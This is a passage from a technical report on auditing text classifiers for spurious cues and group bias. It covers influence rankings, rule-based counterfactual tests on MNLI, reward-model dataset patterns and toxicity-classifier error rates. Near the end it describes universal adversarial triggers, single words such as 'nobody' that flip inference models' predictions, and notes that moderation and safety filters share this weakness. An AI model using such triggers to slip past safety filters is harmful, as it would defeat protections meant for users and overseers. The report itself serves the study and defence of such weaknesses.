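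They also tested the methods with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The students had to use ten misclassified reviews to identify adjectives, first names or pronouns that the researchers had planted in the training reviews. Those who saw influential examples without highlighting found 3.7% of the planted words, and mostly gave up early. The figure rose to 31.6% with word scores for the misclassified review and 47.0% with highlighted influential examples. The sample is small, but the 3.7% result suggests that retrieving training texts doesn't help much without showing people what to look at in them.

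The retrieved examples are more useful when the analyst looks up where they came from. In the forum data, comments that influence the classifier's treatment of "Velmoran" would mostly come from one thread. For "Christmas" in the toy reviews, she could check the posting dates and recompute the PMI using only reviews from December. If the PMI drops to about zero, the spam and the other reviews probably come from different times of year. The same comparison works for sources and individual annotators if somebody kept the records.

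### Testing whether the classifier uses a correlated feature

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method starts with features proposed by a language model rather than with a ranking. It uses statistical tests to remove features that don't correlate with a label, then edits texts to check whether the classifier reacts to the remaining ones.

**Candidate rules.** For MNLI, GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a short piece of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one rule checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. A second language model checked the code against the examples, and faulty rules went back for rewriting. Removing duplicates and rules that still didn't work left 172 of the 625 candidates.

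**Statistical tests.** Each rule and label divide the examples into four groups, according to whether they match the rule and whether they have the label. Fisher's exact test uses the four counts to calculate how likely an association at least as strong as the observed one would be if the rule and the label were independent. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava correct for this, which in practice meant requiring a probability below 0.004. They also require an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the association must also hold in the 30% of examples that they had set aside. They rank the surviving rules by odds ratio, precision and coverage, and keep ten.

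**Screening.** Next they check each rule against training examples that match it but don't have its usual label, such as a hypothesis with "never" that does follow from its premise. A rule passes if the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these examples than on examples that don't match the rule. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

**Counterfactual edits.** A classifier might do this for some other reason, for instance because examples with "never" are also unusual in other ways. So GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. For each accepted rewrite, the researchers compute

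Δp = (probability of the associated label after the edit) − (probability before)

If the average drop is more than three percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level, they conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

These are the ten rules for MNLI. The number of edits is the number of different examples in the final test.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edits | Average change (points) | Confirmed on |
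|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
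| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

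Word counts alone would not show the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, because both models learned from the same data. The difference is also a reason not to reuse one classifier's list of faults for another.

The last row is the pattern from the start of the report that neither classifier seemed to use, but the evidence for non-use is weak. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed on BERT. The rule failed because the drop was not statistically significant with only 27 edits. They calculated that the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. They still think non-use is the better explanation, because the effect was small relative to its variation between examples.

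The wording of the rules suggests that BERT may use the last one too, since nearly every pair that matches it also matches the rule for opposite absolutes, which BERT does use. It would be odd for BERT to react to the wider pattern but not to its most typical case. "Not confirmed" therefore seems fairer than "not used", at least for BERT. The three patterns that only BERT uses are better evidence that a classifier can ignore a correlation in its training data, because they correlate with contradiction in RoBERTa's training data too, yet removing them changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than three points.

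The edits have problems in both directions. In an audit of 50 accepted edits to inference pairs, five narrowed or softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Softening may make a pair less contradictory, in which case the classifier would be right to lower the probability of contradiction. If such edits made up 10% of the total and each lowered that probability by 50 percentage points, they would add five points to the average drop.

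Other edits may leave part of the pattern in place. In one published example, a hypothesis says temples in Nepal can't take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. The edited version says they "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown. The rule's list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as gone. Because an edit usually removes several overlapping patterns, Δp is at best an upper limit on what each one contributes.

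A complete run on MNLI cost less than ten dollars. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model in the discovery stages, the new candidates included nine of the original ten rules. They didn't repeat the edits with the open-weight model.

### What the sentiment result shows

The rules in the film-review experiment described earlier were lists of sentiment words. UNMASK confirmed none of the five rules it could test on SST-2, a set of single sentences, and none of the eight on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as a successful control. They also describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", but that doesn't follow from the result.

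Removing a word that a classifier uses may barely change the prediction if the remaining words are enough to support it. Suppose a positive review contains five words of praise, each with a coefficient of 1.5 in a linear model, and nothing else affects the score. The log-odds are 7.5, and the probability is 99.9%. Removing one word lowers the log-odds to 6.0 and the probability to 99.8%, a drop of about 0.2 points before rounding. Adding the same word to an undecided sentence would raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

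The actual edits were even less likely to produce a drop, since each had to express the same opinion in other words. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. The eight IMDB rules had also passed the screening, meaning BERT over-predicted the associated sentiment when these words appeared in reviews with the opposite sentiment. That may be because such reviews are mixed, but it hardly suggests that BERT ignores the words.

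With the film ratings too, removing the cue flipped far fewer predictions (9%) than contradicting it (34%). So the sentiment result probably means that BERT doesn't need those particular words as long as others still convey the opinion. That helps separate genuine words from artefacts, but a spurious word could go unnoticed for the same reason if other spurious words support it. A review that mentions Spielberg may also name his films and his usual composer, and removing only his surname would leave those in place. To find out whether a classifier uses a cue, the analyst should also test it in texts where it suggests the wrong label.

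### Faults that single words don't reveal

Nine of the ten MNLI rules depend on both sentences, and four of those nine do not depend on any particular word. The three rules about shared words produced the largest drops, but any word can be shared, so a word ranking cannot capture them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues partly recovered the shared-word artefact from influential training examples. When a classifier wrongly predicted entailment, they checked whether the top-scoring word in the influential examples appeared in both sentences. With their best methods, it did in 72% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a random word.

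They found another such fault in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The training examples that most influenced a question like "Is X the same as Y?" tended to have the same form. When they reworded these questions as "Is X and Y the same?", 10% of the answers changed, though none should have. When they asked "Is X different from Y?", all the answers should have changed, but only 23% did. "Same" is plainly relevant to such questions, so a reader who saw it in a ranking would have no reason to suspect a fault.

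An analyst can look for patterns in the data themselves with GrASP, a library that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues released. It takes two sets of texts and describes every word by attributes such as its part of speech, whether it is positive or negative, and the broader categories it belongs to. It then picks the attributes that best separate the two sets and combines them into short sequences. In text-message spam, for instance, it found a positive word followed closely by an article and then a proper noun, as in "awarded a SiPix". A word list would not show this pattern because the individual words vary too much between messages.

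Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave GrASP 10,000 entailed and 10,000 contradicting hypotheses from SNLI and kept patterns that were right at least 75% of the time. Where PMI had listed "outside" and "outdoors" separately, GrASP found a single pattern of a noun followed by a form of "be" and a word for being outside, and 97% of the hypotheses that matched it were entailments. Another pattern grouped "pizza", "lunch", "picnic" and other food words, which might each be too rare to stand out. Hypotheses that matched a pattern of negative verbs, such as "attack", "stole" and "fell", were contradictions 75.7% of the time, perhaps because workers who needed a false sentence invented a mishap. Like PMI scores, these patterns come from the data alone, so a separate test is needed to find out whether a classifier uses them.

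Formatting can be an artefact too. Ebert and colleagues found a tight cluster of non-toxic Wikipedia comments that all began with "redirect talk:", a prefix that appears on more than 1% of the comments in the test set. A ranking might list "redirect" and "talk", but the analyst would still have to notice that they form a fixed opening.

Length and formatting play a larger part in preference data. To train a chatbot, developers often use a reward model, a classifier that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's discovery stages to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing such models. These are some of the patterns they found:

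| Part of the collection | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Refusal when the prompt involves personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
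| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.6 |

A word list could include "sorry", but it could not capture a 300-word limit or a count of bullet points. Some of these patterns are more suspicious than others. The opening phrase does not show whether the mathematics is right, but refusing to give out personal information may be what the safety prompts call for. In that case, the odds ratio of 161 reflects the task rather than a fault.

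Ravuru and Srivastava say that the method "recovers known reward-model biases", but they tested no reward model here. The results describe the collection, and a reward model might or might not rely on any of these patterns. In a sixth part of the collection, which covers precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules was significant. They note that this part could have no surface patterns, or it could have patterns that their rules can't express. Topic and style, for example, are hard to write as a line of code. On toxic comments, most of the rules UNMASK found mention groups of people, which also raises questions of bias.

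### Training text written by a language model

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, and the models repeat patterns in their writing just as crowdworkers do. *Ben-Misandry* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bengali dataset for detecting hostility towards men. Because real examples were scarce, GPT-4.1 wrote all 5,000 comments, in six classes such as threats, mockery and neutral discussion. The best classifier correctly labelled 96.6% of the held-out comments, which GPT-4.1 had also written.

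They then compared SHAP scores for individual predictions with log-odds ratios from the corpus. For a comment in the class "dominance and derailing", the Bengali word for "custody" had the highest SHAP score and was also the word most strongly associated with that class in the data. LIME gave the same top words. This looks like good evidence that the classifier had learned what the class is about.

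Nipu and colleagues warn that all three methods used the same synthetic comments, so their agreement shows only that the classifier reflects the data. GPT-4.1 may express each kind of hostility in fewer ways than real people do, and "custody" may predict the class partly because GPT-4.1 wrote about it repeatedly. They suggest reading the 96.6% mainly as evidence that the classifier can separate six of GPT-4.1's writing styles. Four native speakers checked 500 comments and agreed with most of the labels, but as with SNLI, correct labels don't rule out an artefact in the wording.

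To find out whether the association with "custody" came from real arguments about men or from the generator, the analyst needs comments that people wrote. Comparing counts with the ranking can't distinguish the two, because "custody" would be high in both either way. Even a few hundred human-written comments, labelled by the same rules, would let her recompute the odds ratio for "custody" and see how much of the association is left. A second dataset written by a different language model would be easier to get, but the two models may well produce some of the same artefacts.

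## Finding biases against groups and topics

Counts can show that a group's name is associated with the toxic label in the training data, as "Velmoran" is in the invented forum. Because they don't show how the classifier treats a harmless comment containing the name, the analyst has to look for a learned bias in the classifier's output. The ranking can help her choose which words to test, but she shouldn't test only the words near the top.

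### From the ranking to error rates

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a list of words for groups and topics, and look up each one in the full table of scores, wherever it stands. The list should include plurals and informal names, since a classifier may treat "black" and "blacks" differently.
2. Collect texts that people have judged harmless. Compare how often the classifier flags those that contain the word with how often it flags the rest.
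3. Put the names of several groups into the same sentences and compare the outputs.
4. Read the harmless texts that the classifier flagged.

Suppose a forum's staff have judged 2,200 comments harmless. Of these, 200 name a particular group, and the classifier flags 30 of them (15%). It flags 60 of the other 2,000 (3%). The classifier is therefore five times as likely to flag a harmless comment that names the group as one that doesn't. The overall false-alarm rate of 4.1% (90 out of 2,200) doesn't show this difference.

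With 200 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% runs from about 10% to 20%, well above 3%. Three flagged comments out of 20 would also be 15%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 38%. For a small group, the analyst will probably have to find or write more harmless comments.

The gap could also come from something other than the name. Suppose she splits the same comments by topic and gets these false-alarm rates:

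| Harmless comments | Name the group | Don't name the group |
|---|---|---|
| About immigration | 28 of 140 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| About other topics | 2 of 60 (3%) | 40 of 1,900 (2%) |
| All | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |

In this case the name makes hardly any difference, and the classifier is biased against the topic of immigration. People who write about the group still have more harmless comments removed than others do, but a fix aimed at the group's name would not address the cause.

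Swapping names keeps the topic and the rest of the wording fixed, but testing the swap in one sentence isn't enough. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco et al., 2021) gives an example from a toxicity classifier. The classifier assigned a toxic probability of 0.17 to a sentence that called a well-known politician "an awesome man" and 0.89 to one that called the same politician "an intellectual". An analyst who tried only the first sentence would have concluded that the name didn't trigger a toxic prediction.

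She therefore needs dozens of sentences and should compare the average probability and the share of sentences that cross the threshold. Some of them should be real comments, since invented sentences tend to be shorter and tidier than what people post. She should drop any sentence that stops making sense after the swap, such as one about Muslims fasting for Ramadan.

The same steps would suit a filter that screens messages to a chatbot for attempts to override its instructions. The suspect words might be "ignore" and "jailbreak", and the harmless texts could include questions from people writing about such attacks.

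### Reading the false alarms

Reading the flagged texts shows what kind of mistake causes a high rate. A comment may quote abuse in order to condemn it, or a member of the group may be using a slur about themselves. Sometimes the staff's label is wrong.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined the errors of a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on 20,000 news-site comments from Civil Comments, a public collection with toxicity scores. In the false alarms they looked at, SHAP often gave most of the weight to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term, in a comment that wasn't toxic in context. Integrated Gradients spread the weight over more words, so a ranking built from its scores might make such trigger words harder to spot.

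Dhara and Sheth's evidence for single-word triggers is a handful of cases, and they don't give rates for particular words or groups. One published false alarm is a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses", which some readers would call toxic. The dataset gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and Dhara and Sheth counted everything below 0.5 as harmless, so a few false alarms may be comments that people disagreed about.

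The classifier wrongly flagged 118 of 3,684 harmless comments (3.2%) and missed 120 of 316 toxic ones (38%). Dhara and Sheth take the similar counts as a sign that it leans neither way, but it was far more likely to misjudge a toxic comment than a harmless one. An analyst who compares groups should likewise divide each kind of error by the number of texts in which it could occur.

### Group names beside insults

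Ventura and colleagues also computed a ranking for a toxicity classifier, using a program they call T-EBAnO. It doesn't score words one at a time. It sorts the words of a comment into clusters that the network represents similarly, removes each cluster in turn and records what happens to the class's probability. If P_o is the probability for the original text and P_f the probability without the cluster, the cluster's influence is

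nPIR = s(P_f · b − P_o · a), with a = 1 − P_o/P_f and b = 1 − P_f/P_o

where s(x) = x/(1 + |x|) keeps the result between −1 and 1. If removing a cluster lowers the toxic probability from 0.8 to 0.4, then a is −1, b is 0.5, and the influence is s(1.0) = 0.5. Ventura and colleagues treat 0.5 as the minimum for an informative explanation.

For each class, the program then takes the most influential cluster in every document. Each word in that cluster gets the cluster's whole influence, provided it is positive. The sum over all documents is the word's Global Absolute Influence, GAI(c,w). The program merges forms such as "woman" and "women" before adding. The Global Relative Influence subtracts what the word contributes to other classes:

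GRI(c,w) = max(0, GAI(c,w) − Σ_c′≠c GAI(c′,w))

For example, if "people" has an absolute influence of 60 for the toxic class and 50 for the clean class, its relative influence for the toxic class is 10. If "woman" has absolute influences of 40 and 5, its relative influence is 35. "People" would then rank above "woman" in the absolute list but below it in the relative list.

The classifier, an LSTM trained on Civil Comments, was 90% accurate. Ventura and colleagues explained its predictions for 2,250 comments, about half of them toxic. The relative list for the toxic class included "stupid", "idiot" and "ignorant", but also "woman", "black", "white", "gay" and several politicians' surnames.

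A high influence ranking for group words such as "woman" is a good reason to test those words, but it doesn't establish a bias, because at least two different classifiers could produce it. One might flag any comment that mentions women, while another might flag only comments that insult them. In the second case, "woman" would still appear in many correctly flagged comments, which would raise its influence score. Ventura and colleagues describe the group words both as a sign that the model recognises racist and sexist comments and as a possible sign of prejudice. Only error rates on harmless comments could distinguish these explanations, and they didn't measure any.

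T-EBAnO assigns credit to words by removing them in groups, which makes the list harder to interpret. In one comment that the classifier labelled toxic, the influential words included "black man", "woman", "sexist" and "fool", but "woman" may have received credit that belonged to "fool". Ventura and colleagues conclude that the combination "black man" made the comment toxic, rather than "black" alone, but removing all the adjectives and nouns at once can't show that.

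The relative score also doesn't measure how often a word appears in harmless comments. The program found an informative explanation for 99% of the toxic comments but only 15% of the clean ones, presumably because no particular word makes a comment clean. A group's name could therefore occur in hundreds of harmless comments and still have almost no influence on the clean class to be subtracted from its score.

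T-EBAnO also revealed a possible topic bias in a BERT classifier for film reviews. "Book" was prominent in the relative list for negative reviews. Ventura and colleagues found that reviewers in the data often compared films unfavourably with the books they were based on. A favourable review of an adaptation would suit the second step of the procedure.

### Why the top of the list can miss a bias

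Insults are much stronger evidence of toxicity than the names of groups, so they can take every place on a short list of top-ranked words. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic. "Idiot" appears in 1,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic, and a group's name appears in 2,000, of which 600 are toxic. The PMI with the toxic label is log₂ 8, or 3.0 bits, for "idiot" and log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, for the name. Any insult with a toxic share above 30% would rank above the name. Yet the name appears in 1,400 harmless comments and "idiot" in 200, so a bias against the name could affect many more people who have done nothing wrong.

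Ravuru and Srivastava found this pattern in a version of Civil Comments with labels for eight groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none referred to any of the groups. UNMASK, which tests rules proposed by a language model, did not use the group labels but recovered all the groups except male and female.

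Six of UNMASK's ten rules contained words for the labelled groups, and a seventh was about racism and sexism. The other three covered derogatory words, interjections and frequent use of "you". Rules have an advantage over single words because they can combine many names that are each too rare or too weak to stand out. A group counted as "recovered" if a rule contained a word for it, which is a fairly generous standard, and one rule that listed racial and religious names covered four groups.

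PMI describes the data, not the classifier, so this comparison doesn't show that a word-impact ranking would miss the same groups. T-EBAnO's list, based on a classifier's behaviour on comments from the same source, did include group words. Its absolute score is summed over documents, which favours common words like "black" and "woman" in a way PMI doesn't. Still, an analyst who read only the first ten words of T-EBAnO's list might have seen mostly insults there too.

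Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers used the rules by making counterfactual edits, as they had for MNLI. For five of the ten rules, the table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability BERT assigned to the toxic label.

| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms | −66.8 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 |
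| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |

The results for RoBERTa were similar. The 49-point drop may not be entirely due to bias, because here too the edits removed overlapping patterns together. If a comment contained both "gay" and "idiot", the measured drop for sexual orientation terms included the effect of deleting the insult. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten rules, all but interjections, still had a significant effect on BERT. So BERT does seem to react to the group words, though the effect is probably smaller than the drops in the table.

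T-EBAnO's list included "woman", but UNMASK found neither "male" nor "female". Analysts should therefore write their own list of groups before looking at any ranking, and test every group on it.

### Scoring every word with a reward model

A reward model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers, allows a more exhaustive search than a collection of documents. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

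An analyst who read only the top of these rankings would have seen answers like "love" and "freedom" and missed the low scores for the names of two social groups. For one model, "homosexuals" got the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary, among fragments of computer code. For another, "blacks" was near the bottom, along with "killers" and "massacres".

A low score alone is weak evidence of bias, since hardly anyone would answer this question with the name of any group. It would be fairer to compare the name with another group's name that is about as common in English, because Christian and colleagues found that most of the models scored more frequent words higher.

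They also compared the models with 12,515 users of a website, who had made 1.8 million judgements about which of two things they ranked higher. "Black people" came about 203rd among more than 7,000 items in the users' ranking, but averaged 6,591st in the models' rankings. Some difference was to be expected, because the users weren't a representative sample, saw pictures and could ask for more context, but those factors alone can't easily explain one this large.

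A model may give a group a low score because it penalises any mention of the group, rather than because it associates the group with bad things. In a search for the short answers that one model scored lowest, "Jews" turned up both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. If the model simply associated the word with bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. These answers also contained code fragments, so the evidence is weak. Christian and colleagues suggest that groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training, which would make the penalty a dataset artefact, but they didn't test that explanation.

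A reward model can inherit preferences from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied words for values rather than groups. It found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained language models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both with identical data. If a group's name scores low and the analyst finds no link between it and rejected answers in the training data, they should run the same test on the underlying language model.

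### When a group's name is informative

Whether a classifier can legitimately use a group's name depends partly on its task. If it has to find comments about religion, "Muslim" is relevant evidence. Hate speech is more difficult, because an attack on a group usually has to refer to the group. "They are vermin" may be hate speech if "they" are immigrants but not if "they" are rats, so the classifier needs to consider the name together with the attack.

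*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), an early study of this problem, used a test set of 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained 25 group names in equal proportions. The articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every flagged article was a false alarm. The researchers then removed random subsets of the names, from none to all 25, to see what would happen if the classifier ignored them. As the classifier ignored more names, it raised fewer false alarms but got worse at detecting hate speech.

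Newspaper articles are convenient for such a test because few of them need checking. But they are edited, so a low false-alarm rate on them doesn't guarantee a low rate on slangy posts by members of the group.

Some of the connection between group names and hate speech comes from how researchers collect the data. Hate speech is rare, so they search for examples by keyword, according to the *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on this work. If the keywords include group names, the dataset will exaggerate how often people mention those groups in abuse, much as the single thread did for "Velmoran".

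Even an accurate association can be unfair to use. Suppose that 10% of a forum's comments are toxic, but 30% of those that name a certain group are. Suppose also that an ambiguous comment contains wording that multiplies the odds of toxicity by four. This wording raises the probability of toxicity from 10% to 31% if the comment doesn't name the group (odds of 1:9 become 4:9), and from 30% to 63% if it does (3:7 becomes 12:7). A classifier with a threshold of 50% would therefore flag the wording only when the comment names the group.

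If the percentages are right for the forum, this makes the classifier more accurate on average. But it does so by hiding more harmless comments about that group, because of what other people wrote. The people who run the forum have to decide whether they accept that, and they can't decide it from the classifier's accuracy alone.

### Missing abuse aimed at the group

A classifier can also fail a group by missing abuse, so the analyst should run the second and third steps on abusive texts as well. If the classifier wrongly flags more of the harmless comments that name the group but misses fewer of the abusive ones, the name is probably raising the predicted probability of toxicity in both. If it makes more errors of both kinds, it is worse at telling harmless from abusive comments about that group, perhaps because its training data had too few examples of either.

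Average accuracy can hide missed abuse too, because most comments are harmless. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT classifier classified 92.6% of all comments correctly but missed about 41% of the toxic comments that mentioned Christians. This was its worst result for any combination of label and group, although the main reason may be that it struggles with toxic comments in general. Dhara and Sheth's classifier, which used a different network and much less training data, missed 38% of all toxic comments. Judging whether the BERT classifier protects Christians less than others would require its miss rate for other toxic comments.

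Making a classifier flag fewer harmless comments can also make it miss more toxic ones. With one of the repairs that Ravuru and Srivastava tried, using UNMASK's rules instead of simpler word lists made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic comments about each of the eight groups. An analyst who tested only harmless sentences would have missed the drop in accuracy on toxic ones.

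## Measuring how easily single words mislead the classifier

Even a classifier with no bias against any group may change its prediction when one irrelevant word is added to a text. An analyst can measure how often this happens by inserting top-ranked words into documents where they should make no difference. Moderation and safety filters are text classifiers, so they can have the same weakness.

### The insertion test

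The basic test has four steps:

1. Take a word that ranks high for one class, such as "small" for non-spam toy reviews.
2. Write a short sentence around it that gives no reason to change the label.
3. Add the sentence to every document of the opposite class and measure how much accuracy falls.
4. Repeat with a control word in place of the ranked word.

The control is needed because adding any sentence at all might lower accuracy. The word's own effect is the difference between the two drops.

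Mor and colleagues did this with eight sentences, using words from the top ten of their probabilistic ranking. A dash means the control version left the word out.

| Sentence (ranked word / control) | Added to | Drop with ranked word | Drop with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was a bit (disappointed / unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | Spam reviews | 32 | 2 |
| It is just a (small / usual) item. | Spam reviews | 60 | 8 |
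| This store contained (classic / board) games. | Non-spam reviews | 52 | 0 |
| That game's theme is (love / animals). | Non-spam reviews | 44 | 6 |
| I bought (hand / –) sanitizers. | Negative tweets | 44 | 2 |
| People should (support / back) others more. | Negative tweets | 62 | 1 |
| People shouldn't fret over this (crisis / situation). | Positive tweets | 62 | 2 |
| The pandemic affected (crude / –) oil prices. | Positive tweets | 57 | 7 |

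Mor and colleagues describe these figures inconsistently. In the text and the column heading they are drops in accuracy, but in the table's caption they are the accuracy before and after the change. The caption must be wrong, because the first two sentences were inserted into the same spam reviews. The accuracy "before" would have to be the same for both, but the figures are 32 and 60.

The text also refers to the classifier's overall accuracy, but the figures probably cover just the altered documents. If only the spam reviews changed, overall accuracy could not fall by 60 points unless at least 60% of all the reviews were spam.

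The ranked words caused an average drop of about 52 points, compared with 3.5 for the controls. A gap this large is unlikely to be an accident, and some of the pairs are convincing. For example, "support" and "back" mean the same thing in their sentence, but one caused a drop of 62 points and the other a drop of 1.

Other controls are not as well matched. "It is just a usual item" is odd English, and a game about love differs from a game about animals. Leaving out "hand" or "crude" also makes the sentence one word shorter. "Unsatisfied" means much the same as "disappointed", but it is probably rarer in reviews, so the classifier may have had little chance to learn it.

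Documents were limited to 200 characters, so the 54-character sentence about the game's performance made up at least a fifth of any review it was added to. It would probably mislead the classifier less in a longer review.

### A better test

Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand and don't report how many they tried. This matters because a sentence can look effective just because somebody picked it for working well. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which the researchers searched for neutral phrases that would change the language model Qwen3.6's judgments of logical arguments when placed before them. The chosen phrases changed between 4% and 13% of the answers in seven of eight conditions on the examples used for the search, but none on new forms of argument. An analyst should therefore choose words and sentences on one set of documents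 and measure their effect on another.

She should also use many sentences. "Small" caused a 60-point drop and "disappointed" a 32-point drop, but each word had its own sentence, so the gap may come from the words or from the sentences around them. She can find out which by writing 20 sentences and putting every word into each of them. She should place some of the sentences at the start of the document and some at the end.

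Drawing the controls at random would be better than picking them by hand. They could be 50 words with the same part of speech and about the same frequency as the ranked word. Eshuijs and colleagues did something similar when they traced how an actor's name affected their classifier, replacing the name with random ones of the same length and gender.

Random controls show how much the classifier reacts to any change of wording. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) points out that a 10% flip rate, meaning that 10% of predictions change after an edit, can't be interpreted without knowing how often harmless edits change predictions. The paper uses four kinds of harmless edit, such as changing "said" to "stated" or "Monday" to "Tuesday".

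Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions change, since an edit may break some and repair others. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making edits that preserve meaning, reports an example in which language models answered exam questions. Swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers. The drop of 0 for "board" might likewise be the net result of flips in both directions, so the analyst should count broken and repaired predictions separately.

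Finally, the results need confidence intervals. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses resampling to calculate them for a measure of how often a text's most important word changes after an edit. It randomly draws pairs of original and edited texts with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

For an insertion test, the analyst should resample the inserted sentences as well as the documents. With 1,000 documents and one sentence, a 60-point drop has a confidence interval of only about three points either way, but that interval doesn't reflect how much the drop would vary with other sentences.

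### One word in front of every hypothesis

Mor and colleagues based their test on an older experiment. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for words that change a model's prediction on almost any input. For the inference dataset SNLI, they put a single word in front of every hypothesis. Adding "nobody" raised the share of entailment examples that the Decomposable Attention model labelled as contradictions from 2% to 99.43%.

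The word "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models: ESIM, Decomposable Attention, and a version of Decomposable Attention that represents words in context. The contextual version was affected even though the search for effective words had not used it. All three designs are older than BERT, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Most of the effective words had a high PMI, which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label in the data. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and "never" and "sleeps" were both above the 99th percentile. One exception was "adoptive", which pushed predictions towards "neutral" although its PMI with that label was only at the 27th percentile.

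Wallace and colleagues then tested the link in the other direction, starting from words with a high PMI for contradiction. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses lowered Decomposable Attention's accuracy to between 1% and 4%. Counting words in the training data was therefore enough to find words that misled these models.

"Tv" is better evidence of a weakness than "nobody" or "no" because it doesn't suggest a denial. Adding "nobody" to "people are playing football" makes it ungrammatical, but a reader could still take it as a denial, and "contradiction" would then be a reasonable answer.

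Predictions on contradictions were much harder to flip. The five most effective words lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models rely on shared words to predict entailment, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair.

Wallace and colleagues didn't report how much an arbitrary word lowers accuracy. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small project that builds on the earlier code and data, includes a "random" comparison. In one SNLI test, the "random" word "sisters" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.6%, while "mars", which came from the full search, cut it to 0.1%. The small difference between the two words makes the search look almost unnecessary.

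However, Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words at random and then kept those that did the most damage. "Sisters" was therefore the most damaging word in a smaller search, and its result doesn't show how a typical word would affect accuracy. Their hand-picked words are slightly more informative, although they kept the best of one or two candidates here too. "Spaghetti" lowered accuracy on entailment examples to 19.6% but raised it on contradictions from 79.5% to 89.7%. It seems to push predictions towards "contradiction" whatever the right answer is, so a test on contradictions alone would have made it look helpful.

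Their film-review results have a different problem, because the added words were themselves negative. Putting three "random" words, "pointless sooooo lifeless", in front of positive reviews cut accuracy from 91% to 11%, close to the 9% from the full search. But a reader might well call the altered reviews mixed or negative. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this by excluding sentiment words, and three added words still lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%.

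### Flip capability and robustness

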